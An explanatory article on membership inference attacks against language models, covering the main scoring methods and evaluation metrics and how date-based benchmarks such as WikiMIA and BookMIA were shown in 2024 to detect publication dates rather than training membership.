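# Training cutoffs, post-cutoff data and ground truth in membership inference benchmarks for language models

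## Membership inference and how its success is measured

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular piece of data was in a machine-learning model's training data. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the piece of data is a text, such as a news article, a page of a novel or an exam question. Texts that were in the training data are called members, and all others non-members. A membership inference attack (MIA) is a method that scores how likely a text is to be a member. The word "attack" comes from computer security, though the person running one may well be a publisher or an auditor.

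To test an attack, researchers need texts whose membership status they know independently. This status, whether each text was in the training data, is the ground truth. For most large language models, nobody outside the developer knows it, so it is hard to tell a good attack from a bad one.

### Why people want to know

Membership inference was originally a privacy concern. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a patient's clinical record. Anyone who learns that the record was used to train a model for a certain disease may be able to infer that the patient has the disease.

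The reasons for studying membership inference have shifted with language models. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of the field, found that early studies were mostly about privacy and security, while later ones increasingly concern copyright and contaminated test sets. The New York Times and other publishers have sued AI developers over the use of their articles. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, point out that publishers in such cases have to prove that a developer used their text, while the developer may want to prove that it did not. A company that buys a model may also want to audit it before taking on the legal risk. Contamination is a problem for anyone who compares models, because if the questions of a public test were in the training data, a high score may show only that the model memorised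 the answers.

Different errors matter for these uses. A publisher in court can use an attack that misses most members, as long as it almost never flags a text that the developer didn't use. A developer can't show that a text was absent from the training data by pointing to an attack that found nothing, because, as Shetty and colleagues stress, failing to detect membership isn't evidence of non-membership.

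### The game

Researchers usually measure an attack by playing a simple game many times over. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, wrote down an early version, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, give one for language models. It goes roughly like this:

1. Flip a fair coin. On heads, draw a text at random from the members. On tails, draw one from the non-members.
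2. Hand the text to the attacker, who may query the model and must come back with a score.
3. Compare the score with a threshold. If it is above the threshold, the attacker's guess is "member", and otherwise "non-member".

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker labels as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker labels as members. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as TPR minus FPR, which is 0 for an attacker who ignores the text and guesses, and 1 for an attacker who is never wrong.

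### The scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of the token that actually appears at position $t$, given the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for the texts in the training data, and an attack tries to detect this increase. Every score below is signed so that a higher value suggests membership.

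The simplest score is the loss with its sign flipped. The loss of a text with $N$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

and the attacker scores the text as $-\mathcal{L}(x)$. The trouble is that a text can have a low loss for dull reasons. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes a search for memorised passages in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Many of the passages with the lowest loss were things like "I love you" over and over, or the numbers from 1 to 100. Of 100 low-loss passages from one batch, only 9 turned out to be memorised.

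So most later scores try to correct for how predictable a text is anyway. One cheap way is to run the text through zlib, an ordinary file compressor, and divide:

$$s_{\text{zlib}}(x) = -\frac{\mathcal{L}(x)}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

where $\text{zlib}(x)$ is the compressed size in bits. A repetitive text compresses to very little, so the division makes its score worse. In the same GPT-2 batch, 59 of the 100 passages that the zlib score picked out were memorised.

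In theory, a better correction is to compare the target model with a reference model, which is a second language model whose training data did not include the text. If both models predict the text well, the text is probably just easy to predict. If only the target model does, that suggests the text was in the target model's training data.

$$s_{\text{ref}}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(x) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

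Since the losses are logarithms, this difference is the log of a ratio between the two models' typical per-token probabilities, and people often call it the ratio to a reference model. A suitable reference model is hard to find. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, explain that it should be trained on the same kind of data as the target but on largely different documents. Developers tend to collect everything they can get from the web, so two independent collections overlap. Most of the reference models that Duan, Suri and colleagues tried did poorly.

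*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many models, some with the example being tested and some without it, and checks which group the target model's loss on that example fits better. Training these models multiplies the compute required. On small image classifiers, LiRA caught about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

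Other scores get by with the target model alone. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed Min-K%, on the hunch that an unseen text will usually contain a few tokens to which the model gives very low probability, while a text from the training data will contain fewer. The attacker takes the $k\%$ of tokens with the lowest probability, a set $M_k$, and averages only those:

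$$s_{\text{Min-K\%}}(x) = \frac{1}{|M_k|}\sum_{x_t \in M_k}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In a small search over settings, $k=20$ worked best.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, refined this by comparing each token with its competitors at the same position:

$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a next token drawn from the model's distribution at that position. The final score is the average of the lowest $k\%$ of the $z_t$.

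Suppose there are ten possible next tokens and the actual one has probability 0.2. If the other nine share the remaining 0.8 equally, the actual token is the most likely one and $z_t$ is 2.0. If instead one other token has probability 0.72 and the remaining eight have 0.01 each, $z_t$ is about −0.6. Min-K% treats the two cases alike because the actual token has the same probability in both. Min-K%++ counts only the first as a sign of membership.

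All of these scores need probabilities, and a company that sells access to a model may return nothing except text. In that situation the attacker can sample. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, cut the text in two, give the model the first part, and ask for many continuations $o_1, \dots, o_d$. They then compare each continuation with the real second part, $y$:

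$$s_{\text{sample}}(x) = \max_i \, \text{Cov}_L(o_i, y)$$

$\text{Cov}_L(o_i, y)$ is the share of tokens in $y$ that fall inside a run of at least $L$ tokens also present in $o_i$. Taking the maximum makes sense if a model is unlikely to reproduce a long stretch of an unseen text by luck, because one close match is then stronger evidence than many poor ones. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes a similar attack that measures overlap with ROUGE-N, the share of the real text's n-grams (runs of $n$ words) that appear in a sample. Hallinan and colleagues found that their attack tends to improve as they draw more samples, but each sample requires another paid query.

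The scores therefore differ a good deal in what they demand:

- Loss, zlib and Min-K% need the probability of each actual token.
- Min-K%++ needs the whole distribution over possible tokens at every position.
- The reference score needs token probabilities from two models.
- LiRA needs the means to train models, and something like the original data to train them on.
- Sampling needs only text.

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes that many commercial services do not give access even to probabilities. The names for these levels of access vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues call access to probabilities "grey-box", while Shi and colleagues and Meeus and colleagues call it "black-box". Meeus and colleagues use "no-box" for access to text alone.

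### What counts as a good result

Each threshold gives a different pair of TPR and FPR, so researchers most often summarize an attack by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. The AUC equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. If three members score 9, 6 and 3, and three non-members score 7, 4 and 2, the member has the higher score in six of the nine possible pairs, and the AUC is 6/9, or about 0.67.

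AUC averages the TPR over all FPRs, including those too high to be useful. Half of that range lies above 50%, where an attacker wrongly flags more than half of all non-members and learns very little about any one text. Carlini and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the TPR at a low, fixed FPR. A common choice for language models is 1%. With 100 members and 100 non-members, a 1% FPR means that exactly one non-member scores above the threshold. If four members also score above it, the TPR at 1% FPR is 4%. Random scoring would give about 1%.

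The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about an attack. An attack might identify 10 of 100 members with certainty and score the other 90 just like non-members. Its AUC would be only 0.55, barely above chance, but its TPR at 1% FPR would be about 11%. An attack can also seem useful on average but fail on the examples that matter most for TPR at low FPR. When Carlini and colleagues ran the loss attack on an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most confident.

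*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of the same point from language models. The researchers inserted documents into part of the training of a small open model, choosing which ones by coin flip. Their reference model was close to ideal because it was a copy whose training data differed only where they had made the insertions. The AUC for documents inserted once was 0.767, and the TPR at 1% FPR was 3.8%.

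Neither number answers what a judge or an editor would actually ask, which is how likely it is that a flagged text really was a member. That is the precision, and it depends on how common members are among the texts under test. If $\pi$ is the share of members, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

An attack with a TPR of 3.8% and an FPR of 1% has a precision that depends on $\pi$, the share of texts that are members. When half the texts are members, as in the coin-flip game, precision is 79%. It drops to 30% when one text in ten is a member, and to under 4% when one in a hundred is, so nearly every text flagged as a member is a non-member. Benchmarks usually have equal numbers of members and non-members, so they overstate the precision an attack would have on texts where members are rarer. Outside a benchmark, $\pi$ is often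 unknown, so Carlini and colleagues prefer to report TPR and FPR, which don't depend on it.

### The condition on which everything rests

These numbers measure how well an attack detects membership only if the members and non-members come from the same distribution. Someone who sees the text but not the model should do no better than chance at telling them apart.

Yeom and colleagues show why this is enough. If a text $z$ is equally likely to come up in either draw, then by Bayes' rule

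$$\Pr[\text{member} \mid z] = \frac{\tfrac12 \Pr[z \mid \text{member}]}{\tfrac12 \Pr[z \mid \text{member}] + \tfrac12 \Pr[z \mid \text{non-member}]} = \frac12$$

The text alone does not indicate whether it was in the training data. Any success above chance must therefore come from the model, which is evidence that the model retains a trace of its training data.

Wang and colleagues illustrate how a flaw in the test set can inflate an attack's AUC without being visible in the score. Suppose the words "The quick, brown fox jumps" are added to the start of every member in an ordinary set of members and non-members. A person can then sort the set perfectly without using the model. An attack that responds to the phrase also gets an AUC of 1.0, even if the model retained nothing from its training data.

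Real collections can accidentally contain similar clues to membership, such as a topic, a format or the name of a recent event. Publication dates became a popular source of membership labels in 2023, but in 2024 researchers found that texts split by date contain such clues. The usual check is a blind baseline, a classifier that guesses membership from the text without access to the model. If the classifier beats chance, the condition is not met.

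### How small models met it, and why large ones don't

Early work met the condition with little effort. Shokri and colleagues took existing datasets of records such as purchases, hospital stays and images, and split them at random before training. They trained on one part and held out another of equal size. The random split gave both parts the same distribution, and their equal size set the baseline for guessing at 0.5.

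They also used the same idea in an attack. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, 20 of them for the purchase data, each on records they had chosen. Since they knew which records each shadow model was trained on, they could train a classifier to tell members from non-members by a model's output, and then apply it to the target. On models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 purchase records, the attack's median precision was 0.94 and 0.74 respectively. Some of the targets were badly overfitted, meaning that they did much better on their training data than on new data, which makes members easier to spot, but there was no doubt about which records were members.

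Large language models do not fit this arrangement in several ways. As Meeus and colleagues observe, training one costs too much for anyone to do it just to play the game, so the researcher has only a single training run, over which they had no control. The developer usually keeps the corpus secret. There is also generally no held-out half, because the developer had no reason to set aside a random share of the documents for outsiders to test with. Anything the researcher collects afterwards as a substitute may differ from the training data in ways unrelated to membership.

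One way to get reliable membership labels is to train models for the purpose, at a size the budget allows. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled the LiRA attack to language models with up to a billion parameters. The attack succeeded, but with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. This is good evidence that membership leaves some trace in such models, though it doesn't provide labels for a model someone else has already trained.

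Apart from the labels, there is reason to expect a training record to leave a weaker trace in a large language model. Developers typically train on the main corpus about once, whereas the classifiers in older studies were often trained on each record many times. Duan and colleagues found that attacks work better as the number of passes increases.

They also found that the distinction between members and non-members is blurry. They measured what share of the 7-grams (sequences of about seven words) in held-out documents from the Pile, a public training corpus, also occur in its training portion. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles and 76.9% for GitHub code. A document can therefore be a non-member in the strict sense even though much of its wording is in the training data. When an attack scores near 0.5 on a fair test, the attack may be weak, the trace left by training may be faint,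 or the distinction may mean little for those texts.

### Stages of training and degrees of openness

A language model's training data consists of several collections, because training happens in stages. Banaei and colleagues describe these stages for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training, the broad first stage, used 4 trillion tokens of web-scale text. Mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, used another 50 billion tokens while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) fell steadily to zero. Post-training then tuned the model on example instructions and answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for solutions that a program can check. The datasets used in post-training are together called the post-training mix.

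A text can enter the training data at any of these stages. A news article may be absent from the pre-training corpus but present in the mid-training data, and an exam question may appear only in the post-training mix. Researchers who call a text a non-member therefore need to rule out every stage or specify which one they mean.

How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer releases. A fully open model, such as Pythia or a model in the OLMo family, comes with its training data and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Wang and colleagues' method requires the data, the checkpoints and the exact order of the training examples. An open-weight model, such as one in the Llama or Qwen family, comes with parameters that anyone can run, but without its training data. A closed model, such as GPT-4o, is available only through the developer's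 service, and the developer has not disclosed its training data.

With an open-weight model, a researcher can compute every token probability, and therefore every score above except those that need a suitable reference model, but may still have no ground truth to check the scores against. With a closed model, the researcher often lacks the probabilities too. Hallinan and colleagues tested their sampling attack on OpenAI's models with texts labeled by publication date. They knew the dates might distort the results, but used these texts because hardly any other benchmarks exist for such models.

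## 2023: publication dates become membership labels

In October 2023, two research groups independently proposed similar ways to label texts as members or non-members without seeing a model's training data. Both used publication dates, since a model can't have been trained on text written after its training data was collected. A researcher can take a source that most developers use, such as Wikipedia, and label its older texts members and those published after the model's training cutoff non-members.

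### WikiMIA

Shi and colleagues built the WikiMIA benchmark to test their Min-K% attack. They chose January 1, 2023 as the dividing date and collected Wikipedia event pages created after that date. After removing lists and timelines, they had 394 pages to use as non-members. For members, they randomly sampled 394 event pages created before 2017, reasoning that many models at the time were newer than that and had Wikipedia in their training data.

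They had good reason to use only pages about events. Nobody could have written an account of a 2023 election result in 2021, but a page created in 2023 about a medieval king may repeat sentences that have been on the web for years, so its creation date is weak evidence that its text is new.

They cut the pages to 32, 64, 128 or 256 words and scored each length separately, because they expected short texts to be harder to classify. Sun and Cai (2026), in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, count 776 texts at 32 words, 250 at 128 and only 82 at 256. If about half of those 82 are non-members, a single false positive puts the FPR above 2%, so this set is too small to measure the TPR at 1% FPR.

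Shi and colleagues also made a second version of the benchmark, in which ChatGPT reworded every text. They tested five models with released weights and reported these AUCs:

| Model | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%, reworded texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| OPT-66B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

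Averaged over the models and both versions, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.72 and the loss attack 0.67. At a 5% FPR, Min-K% identified 22% of members and the loss attack 19%, so neither would be much use for deciding about a single text. The AUC rose with the size of the LLaMA model and the length of the text, as one would expect if the attacks were detecting memorised text. Rewording made little difference, which is a little odd because the models were not trained on the reworded sentences. Perhaps models retain the content of an article as well as its wording.

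### BookMIA and the test on GPT-3

The same paper applies the idea to books and to a closed model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. For non-members, Shi and colleagues took 50 books first published in 2023. Members were harder to identify, so they used 50 books that ChatGPT appeared to have memorised, based on *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023). *Speak, Memory* had tested whether OpenAI's models could supply a character's name removed from a passage.

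Shi and colleagues took 100 random 512-word snippets from each of the 100 books, 10,000 in total, and later released them as BookMIA. Shi, Ajith and colleagues recommend the dataset on its download page, *BookMIA Datasets*, for OpenAI models released before 2023.

Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.88 on these snippets, against 0.84 for the loss attack. Min-K% did much better here than on WikiMIA, but the members were books that a related model was already known to have memorized. Chang and colleagues found that OpenAI's models memorize a book better when its passages appear often on the web. The 0.88 is therefore weak evidence of how well Min-K% would do on an obscure novel that was in the training data once.

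Shi and colleagues then used the attack to look for copyrighted books. They picked the threshold that classified the most BookMIA snippets correctly and applied it to 100 other books drawn at random from the copyrighted titles in Books3, a collection of pirated books. For each book, they computed the share of 100 snippets that the attack classified as members. The share was above half for nearly 90% of the books, and for some, such as *The Violin of Auschwitz*, it was 100%. They called this strong evidence that GPT-3's training data included copyrighted books from Books3.

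If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 means that the best threshold misclassifies about one snippet in five. It would therefore label around 20% of the snippets from an unseen book as members, so a share above 50% for nearly every book is hard to explain by ordinary errors.

But that error rate comes from books published in 2023. The test included no older books known to be absent from the training data, so the conclusion depends on unseen older books scoring like unseen books from 2023. Even if the model did train on these texts, the scores can't show that OpenAI got them from Books3.

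### Whole books and papers

The second group, Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023), wanted to label whole documents rather than snippets. In *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, they proposed using documents that appeared after a model's release, or after its developer had gathered the training data, as non-members. They targeted OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. Its training corpus, RedPajama, is public, so they could check their labels against it.

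They built two datasets:

- **Books.** The members came from a set of 28,752 English books that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, had put online by February 10, 2019. The non-members came from 9,542 English books that the library added later.
- **Papers.** The members came from about 1.5 million papers on the preprint site arXiv, in a corpus that ran to February 2023. The non-members came from about 155,000 papers posted from March 2023 onwards.

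They sampled 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each dataset, using only documents at least 5,000 tokens long. Their attack takes the model's probability for every token in a document, adjusts it for how rare the token is and how far it fell below the probability of the model's top choice, and sorts the results into a histogram with 1,000 bins. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns from 1,600 labeled histograms and predicts the labels of the other 400. They repeated this five times so that each document was in the test set once.

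The average AUC was 0.856 for books and 0.678 for papers, and the TPR at 1% FPR was about 19% and 6%, respectively. Simpler attacks, including Min-K%, never exceeded an AUC of 0.57 on either dataset. AUC rose with the amount of text, as it had on WikiMIA, from 0.62 with 100 tokens from each book to 0.83 with 25,000. Model size hardly affected the results, although earlier research had found that larger models memorise more.

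Meeus and colleagues knew that their classifier might pick up differences unrelated to membership. The later uploads to Project Gutenberg had a different mix of original publication years, so they kept only books first published between 1850 and 1910, which made the two groups' publication years similar. This apparently wasn't enough, as they later added a footnote warning that the high scores may reflect other differences between the two collections rather than memorisation.

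### The case for using dates

The method is still useful because it requires only a public timestamp and a rough idea of when the developer stopped collecting data, so researchers can use it even on closed models. It also lets them test attacks on the large models that publishers and auditors care about, not only on small ones trained for the purpose.

The non-members also overlap unusually little with the training data. An account of an event that happened after the cutoff may contain stock phrases, but no earlier document can have reported what happened. Held-out documents, by contrast, often share much of their wording with the rest of a corpus, as Duan and colleagues found with the Pile. Even a developer who can search the whole corpus for a text may miss a paraphrase or a translation.

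The labels are also easy to renew. Shi and colleagues automated their data collection so that they could add newer events for newer models. How quickly new non-members accumulate depends on the source. Meeus and colleagues note that arXiv receives more than 10,000 papers a month, so an auditor could collect 1,000 non-members almost immediately, while Project Gutenberg adds only a handful of books a day.

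Other researchers quickly adopted the idea. In a later review, Meeus and colleagues identified at least ten new attacks, the latest from September 2024, tested on these datasets or similar ones. WikiMIA was still in use in August 2026, when Sun and Cai trained an attack on part of it and reported AUCs between 0.953 and 0.983 on the rest.

### Two labels of unequal strength

WikiMIA's non-member labels deserve more confidence than its member labels. Sun and Cai call its old articles "plausible members" and say that articles from after the cutoff are "necessarily absent". If the cutoff is right, the later articles didn't exist when the training data was collected. The member label is a guess that the developer used Wikipedia, that the page survived any filtering, and that its wording matches the training copy. A page created in 2015 may have changed a good deal since.

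It is possible to work out how much wrong guesses matter. Let $A$ be the AUC an attack would have with correct labels, and let $g$ be the share of supposed members that were never in the training data. If these mislabeled texts score like any other non-member, they beat a real non-member half the time, so

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-g)\,A + \frac{g}{2}$$

An attack with a true AUC of 0.80 would score 0.77 if a tenth of the member labels were wrong, and 0.65 if half were. The error is probably small for Wikipedia, since nearly every developer uses it, but it could be large for little-known books. This is presumably why BookMIA uses books that ChatGPT had visibly memorised.

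Non-member labels are also certain only if the date is when the text was written, not just when one website added it. WikiMIA's events meet this condition. The Project Gutenberg books don't, because a novel from 1870 that the library added in 2021 may have been elsewhere on the web for years. Meeus and colleagues could use their knowledge of RedPajama to rule out overlap, but someone auditing a closed model couldn't check this way.

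### The validity period

A date-based benchmark works only for some models. Let $T$ be a model's training cutoff. Suppose all the presumed members date from before $a$ and all the presumed non-members from after $b$, where $a$ is earlier than $b$.

If $T$ is later than $b$, some of the supposed non-members existed while the developer was still collecting data, so the model may have trained on them. If $T$ is earlier than $a$, some of the supposed members may not have existed yet. The labels can therefore be right only if

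$$a \le T \le b$$

This range is the benchmark's validity period. Its upper limit guarantees that the non-member labels are correct, but its lower limit ensures only that the supposed members were available to the developer.

For WikiMIA, $a$ is the start of 2017 and $b$ is the start of 2023. The stated pre-training data cutoff for Meta's LLaMA 2, September 2022, falls between these dates. Every member page had existed for more than five years by then, and every non-member page appeared at least three months later.

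GPT-4o is outside the period, since Hallinan and colleagues give its cutoff as late 2023. Shi and colleagues published WikiMIA in October 2023, so most or all of their non-member pages already existed when GPT-4o's data ended, and OpenAI could have collected them along with the member pages. The formula above also applies here, with $g$ as the share of supposed non-members that were in the training data. If $g$ is close to 1, even a perfect attack scores about 0.5. A researcher who overlooked the dates might then conclude that GPT-4o is well protected against membership inference, when both groups consisted of members.

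Researchers often state the period in terms of release dates. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, limit WikiMIA to models released between 2017 and 2023, and *MIA-Tuner* (2024) limits it to those released before 2023. The pre-2023 limit protects the non-member labels, because a model's training data must end before its release, but it excludes more models than necessary. It rules out LLaMA 2, released in July 2023, and Pythia, released in April 2023 with a corpus from 2020, although both are inside the period.

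WikiMIA's non-member labels are less certain for Falcon-7B. Its developer trained the model in March 2023, and a few of the labels could be wrong if the corpus included web pages from that January or February.

The gap between $a$ and $b$ determines how many models a benchmark can test. Choosing an earlier $a$ is easy because old text is plentiful, but it puts more years between the two groups and makes them less alike. In practice, $b$ is the limiting date, because developers train each new generation of models on more recent data.

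A benchmark becomes outdated faster for closed models, because companies withdraw the old versions that it can still test. When Yi and Li ran their experiments, the oldest Gemini model that Google still offered had a cutoff of June 2024, about 17 months after WikiMIA's validity period ended. Researchers had to build successors to WikiMIA with later dates to test such models.

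## 2024: the benchmarks turn out to detect dates

Date-based benchmarks assume that a model scores an article from 2016 about the same as one from 2023 if it has trained on neither. If older text scores higher anyway, an attack can do well on WikiMIA without detecting membership. In February 2024, Duan and colleagues published the first strong evidence of this problem, and by the end of June three other groups had reached the same conclusion by different methods.

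### The same attacks on a random split

Duan and colleagues tested attacks on Pythia because its training corpus, the Pile, has a held-out portion drawn at random from the same sources. They took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven sources, including Wikipedia, arXiv and GitHub, and cut each text to at most 200 words. They ran the loss, zlib, reference and Min-K% attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters, along with a "neighbourhood" attack, which compares a text's loss with the losses of slightly altered copies.

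No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub, where the best reached about 0.7. The GitHub result probably reflects a flaw in the test. Duan and colleagues had removed held-out files that overlapped heavily with the training data, and since most code is repetitive, the files that remained were unusual. Meeus and colleagues later distinguished these files from training files with an AUC of 0.68, without using a language model.

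Duan and colleagues then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created between August 2023 and January 2024, more than three years after the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. These are the AUCs for the largest model:

| Attack | Non-members from the Pile's held-out portion | Non-members from 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.626 |
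| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Reference | 0.579 | 0.796 |

Only the non-members had changed in the right-hand column, but its results would have counted as a success in 2023. The later articles also gave a misleading comparison of the attacks, because Min-K% beat the loss attack by 0.039 on them but by only 0.001 on the random split.

The arXiv test compared members, all posted before July 2020, with non-members from each of seven months. The AUC was 0.723 with non-members from August 2020 and 0.795 with those from June 2023. No attack had exceeded 0.555 on the random split, so most of the increase appeared in the first month. That is plausible because the members came from arXiv's whole history, so even papers posted one month after the cutoff were years newer than many of them.

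The shift also makes any threshold set on later texts unreliable. Duan and colleagues chose thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the 2023–24 Wikipedia articles, then applied them to the Pile's held-out articles. The loss threshold flagged 9.8% of these, and the Min-K% threshold 10.3%. A publisher who relied on the 1% rate would make false accusations about ten times as often as expected.

Duan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the exact datasets used in the 2023 papers, so they said it was inconclusive whether dates alone explained those papers' results.

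### Why newer text looks like unseen text

A model whose data ends in 2020 gives a low probability to the name "ChatGPT", which appears nowhere in that data, and to the year "2023", which appears rarely. Later text contains more of these improbable tokens, along with new topics and phrases, so the model's loss on it is higher. This difference in loss would exist even if the model had trained on none of the older texts in the benchmark.

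The gap in average score between older members and newer non-members therefore has two parts:

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{date}} + \Delta_{\text{training}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{date}}$ is how much higher older text scores just because it is older, and $\Delta_{\text{training}}$ is how much a text's score rises when a model trains on it. A date-based benchmark measures only their sum. A random split makes $\Delta_{\text{date}}$ zero, leaving only $\Delta_{\text{training}}$, the effect that membership inference is meant to detect.

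It is possible to estimate the size of each part roughly. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, and $\Delta$ is in standard deviations, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the loss attack in the table above, the total gap is 0.66 and the gap on the random split is 0.06. On this estimate, dates account for about nine-tenths of the attack's apparent success. For the reference attack they account for about three-quarters.

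Min-K% is especially sensitive to new names because it averages only the least likely tokens. Suppose a 100-token text contains four single-token names, each with a log-probability of −12 instead of the −6 it would have if it were familiar. The average loss rises by 4 × 6 / 100, or 0.24. With K = 20, Min-K% averages 20 tokens, so if the four names are among them either way, its score falls by 4 × 6 / 20, or 1.2. Min-K% scores also vary more from text to text, so the effect on AUC is smaller than one would expect from these shifts alone.

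The reference attack had the highest AUC of all on the later articles, although a reference model might be expected to cancel the effect, since new names should raise the loss of both models. Duan and colleagues suspect the attack did so well because their reference model was trained on newer data than Pythia, including a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Recent articles raised its loss less, so the difference between the two losses partly measured how recent an article was.

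The same mechanism explains some results on WikiMIA that had looked like evidence of memorisation. Rewording the articles with ChatGPT made little difference, probably because it kept the names and dates. Longer texts were easier to classify, but they also contain more dated words. Larger models gave higher AUCs, but the same happened in Duan and colleagues' shifted test, where the reference attack's AUC rose from 0.602 on the 160-million-parameter model to 0.796 on the 12-billion-parameter one. On the random split it rose only from 0.515 to 0.579.

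### Replacing the members with unseen text

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, ran the opposite experiment, which makes $\Delta_{\text{training}}$ zero and leaves only the difference in dates. They kept WikiMIA's articles from 2023 but replaced its older articles with Wikipedia text from the Pile's held-out portion. Pythia had trained on neither group, so an attack that detects membership should have an AUC of about 0.5.

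Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7, about the same as on the original WikiMIA. When Maini and colleagues compared the held-out Wikipedia text with real members, the AUC was close to 0.5. So Min-K% could separate old articles from new ones, but not the old articles Pythia had trained on from those it hadn't.

This is the most direct evidence against the 2023 results, because it tests what the attack responds to as well as whether the benchmark is fair. One objection is that the held-out articles weren't really unseen, since much of their wording also occurs in the training data. Maini and colleagues largely accept this. They think the attack infers whether a model has trained on a concept, not on an individual sentence. That could be useful, but it wouldn't help a publisher who has to show that a developer used a particular article.

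Maini and colleagues also found that Min-K%'s AUC ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 depending on which random subsets of the Pile's training and held-out texts they used. A researcher who drew only one subset and got 0.7 could easily mistake a lucky draw for a working attack. They therefore recommend repeating each test on several random splits and several kinds of text, and checking for false positives as well as misses. They tried many attacks on 20 parts of the Pile, and none worked on all of them. They proposed pooling weak evidence from many texts to test a whole dataset at once.

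### Guessing without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, asked how well someone could do on the published benchmarks without any access to the target model. They used three simple methods:

- **Date detection** finds the dates in a text and guesses "member" if they all fall before some threshold.
- **A bag-of-words classifier** learns which words are typical of members and non-members, ignoring their order.
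- **Greedy selection** searches for words or short phrases that appear in many members and hardly any non-members, and guesses "member" whenever one turns up.

They trained the classifiers on part of each benchmark and tested them on the rest. In this table, the percentages are TPRs at the stated FPR, and the first two arXiv rows differ in whether the benchmark uses snippets or full papers:

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
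|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Duan and colleagues' later Wikipedia articles | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Duan and colleagues' later arXiv papers (snippets) | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month (full papers) | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
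| LAION-MI (images with captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The blind baseline beat the best attack on all eight benchmarks, though sometimes only narrowly. On WikiMIA, a bag-of-words classifier identified 94.7% of members, and date detection alone identified 52.3%, which was still more than the best attack. For the full arXiv papers, Das and colleagues looked only at the years in the citations. Guessing "member" when a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later identified 10.6% of members with no false positives.

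The comparison is a little unfair to the attacks, because the blind classifiers learned from labeled examples, while an attack like Min-K% gets none. A higher blind score still shows that success on the benchmark is no evidence of membership inference, since a classifier can predict the labels from the text alone. It doesn't prove that an attack works by detecting dates.

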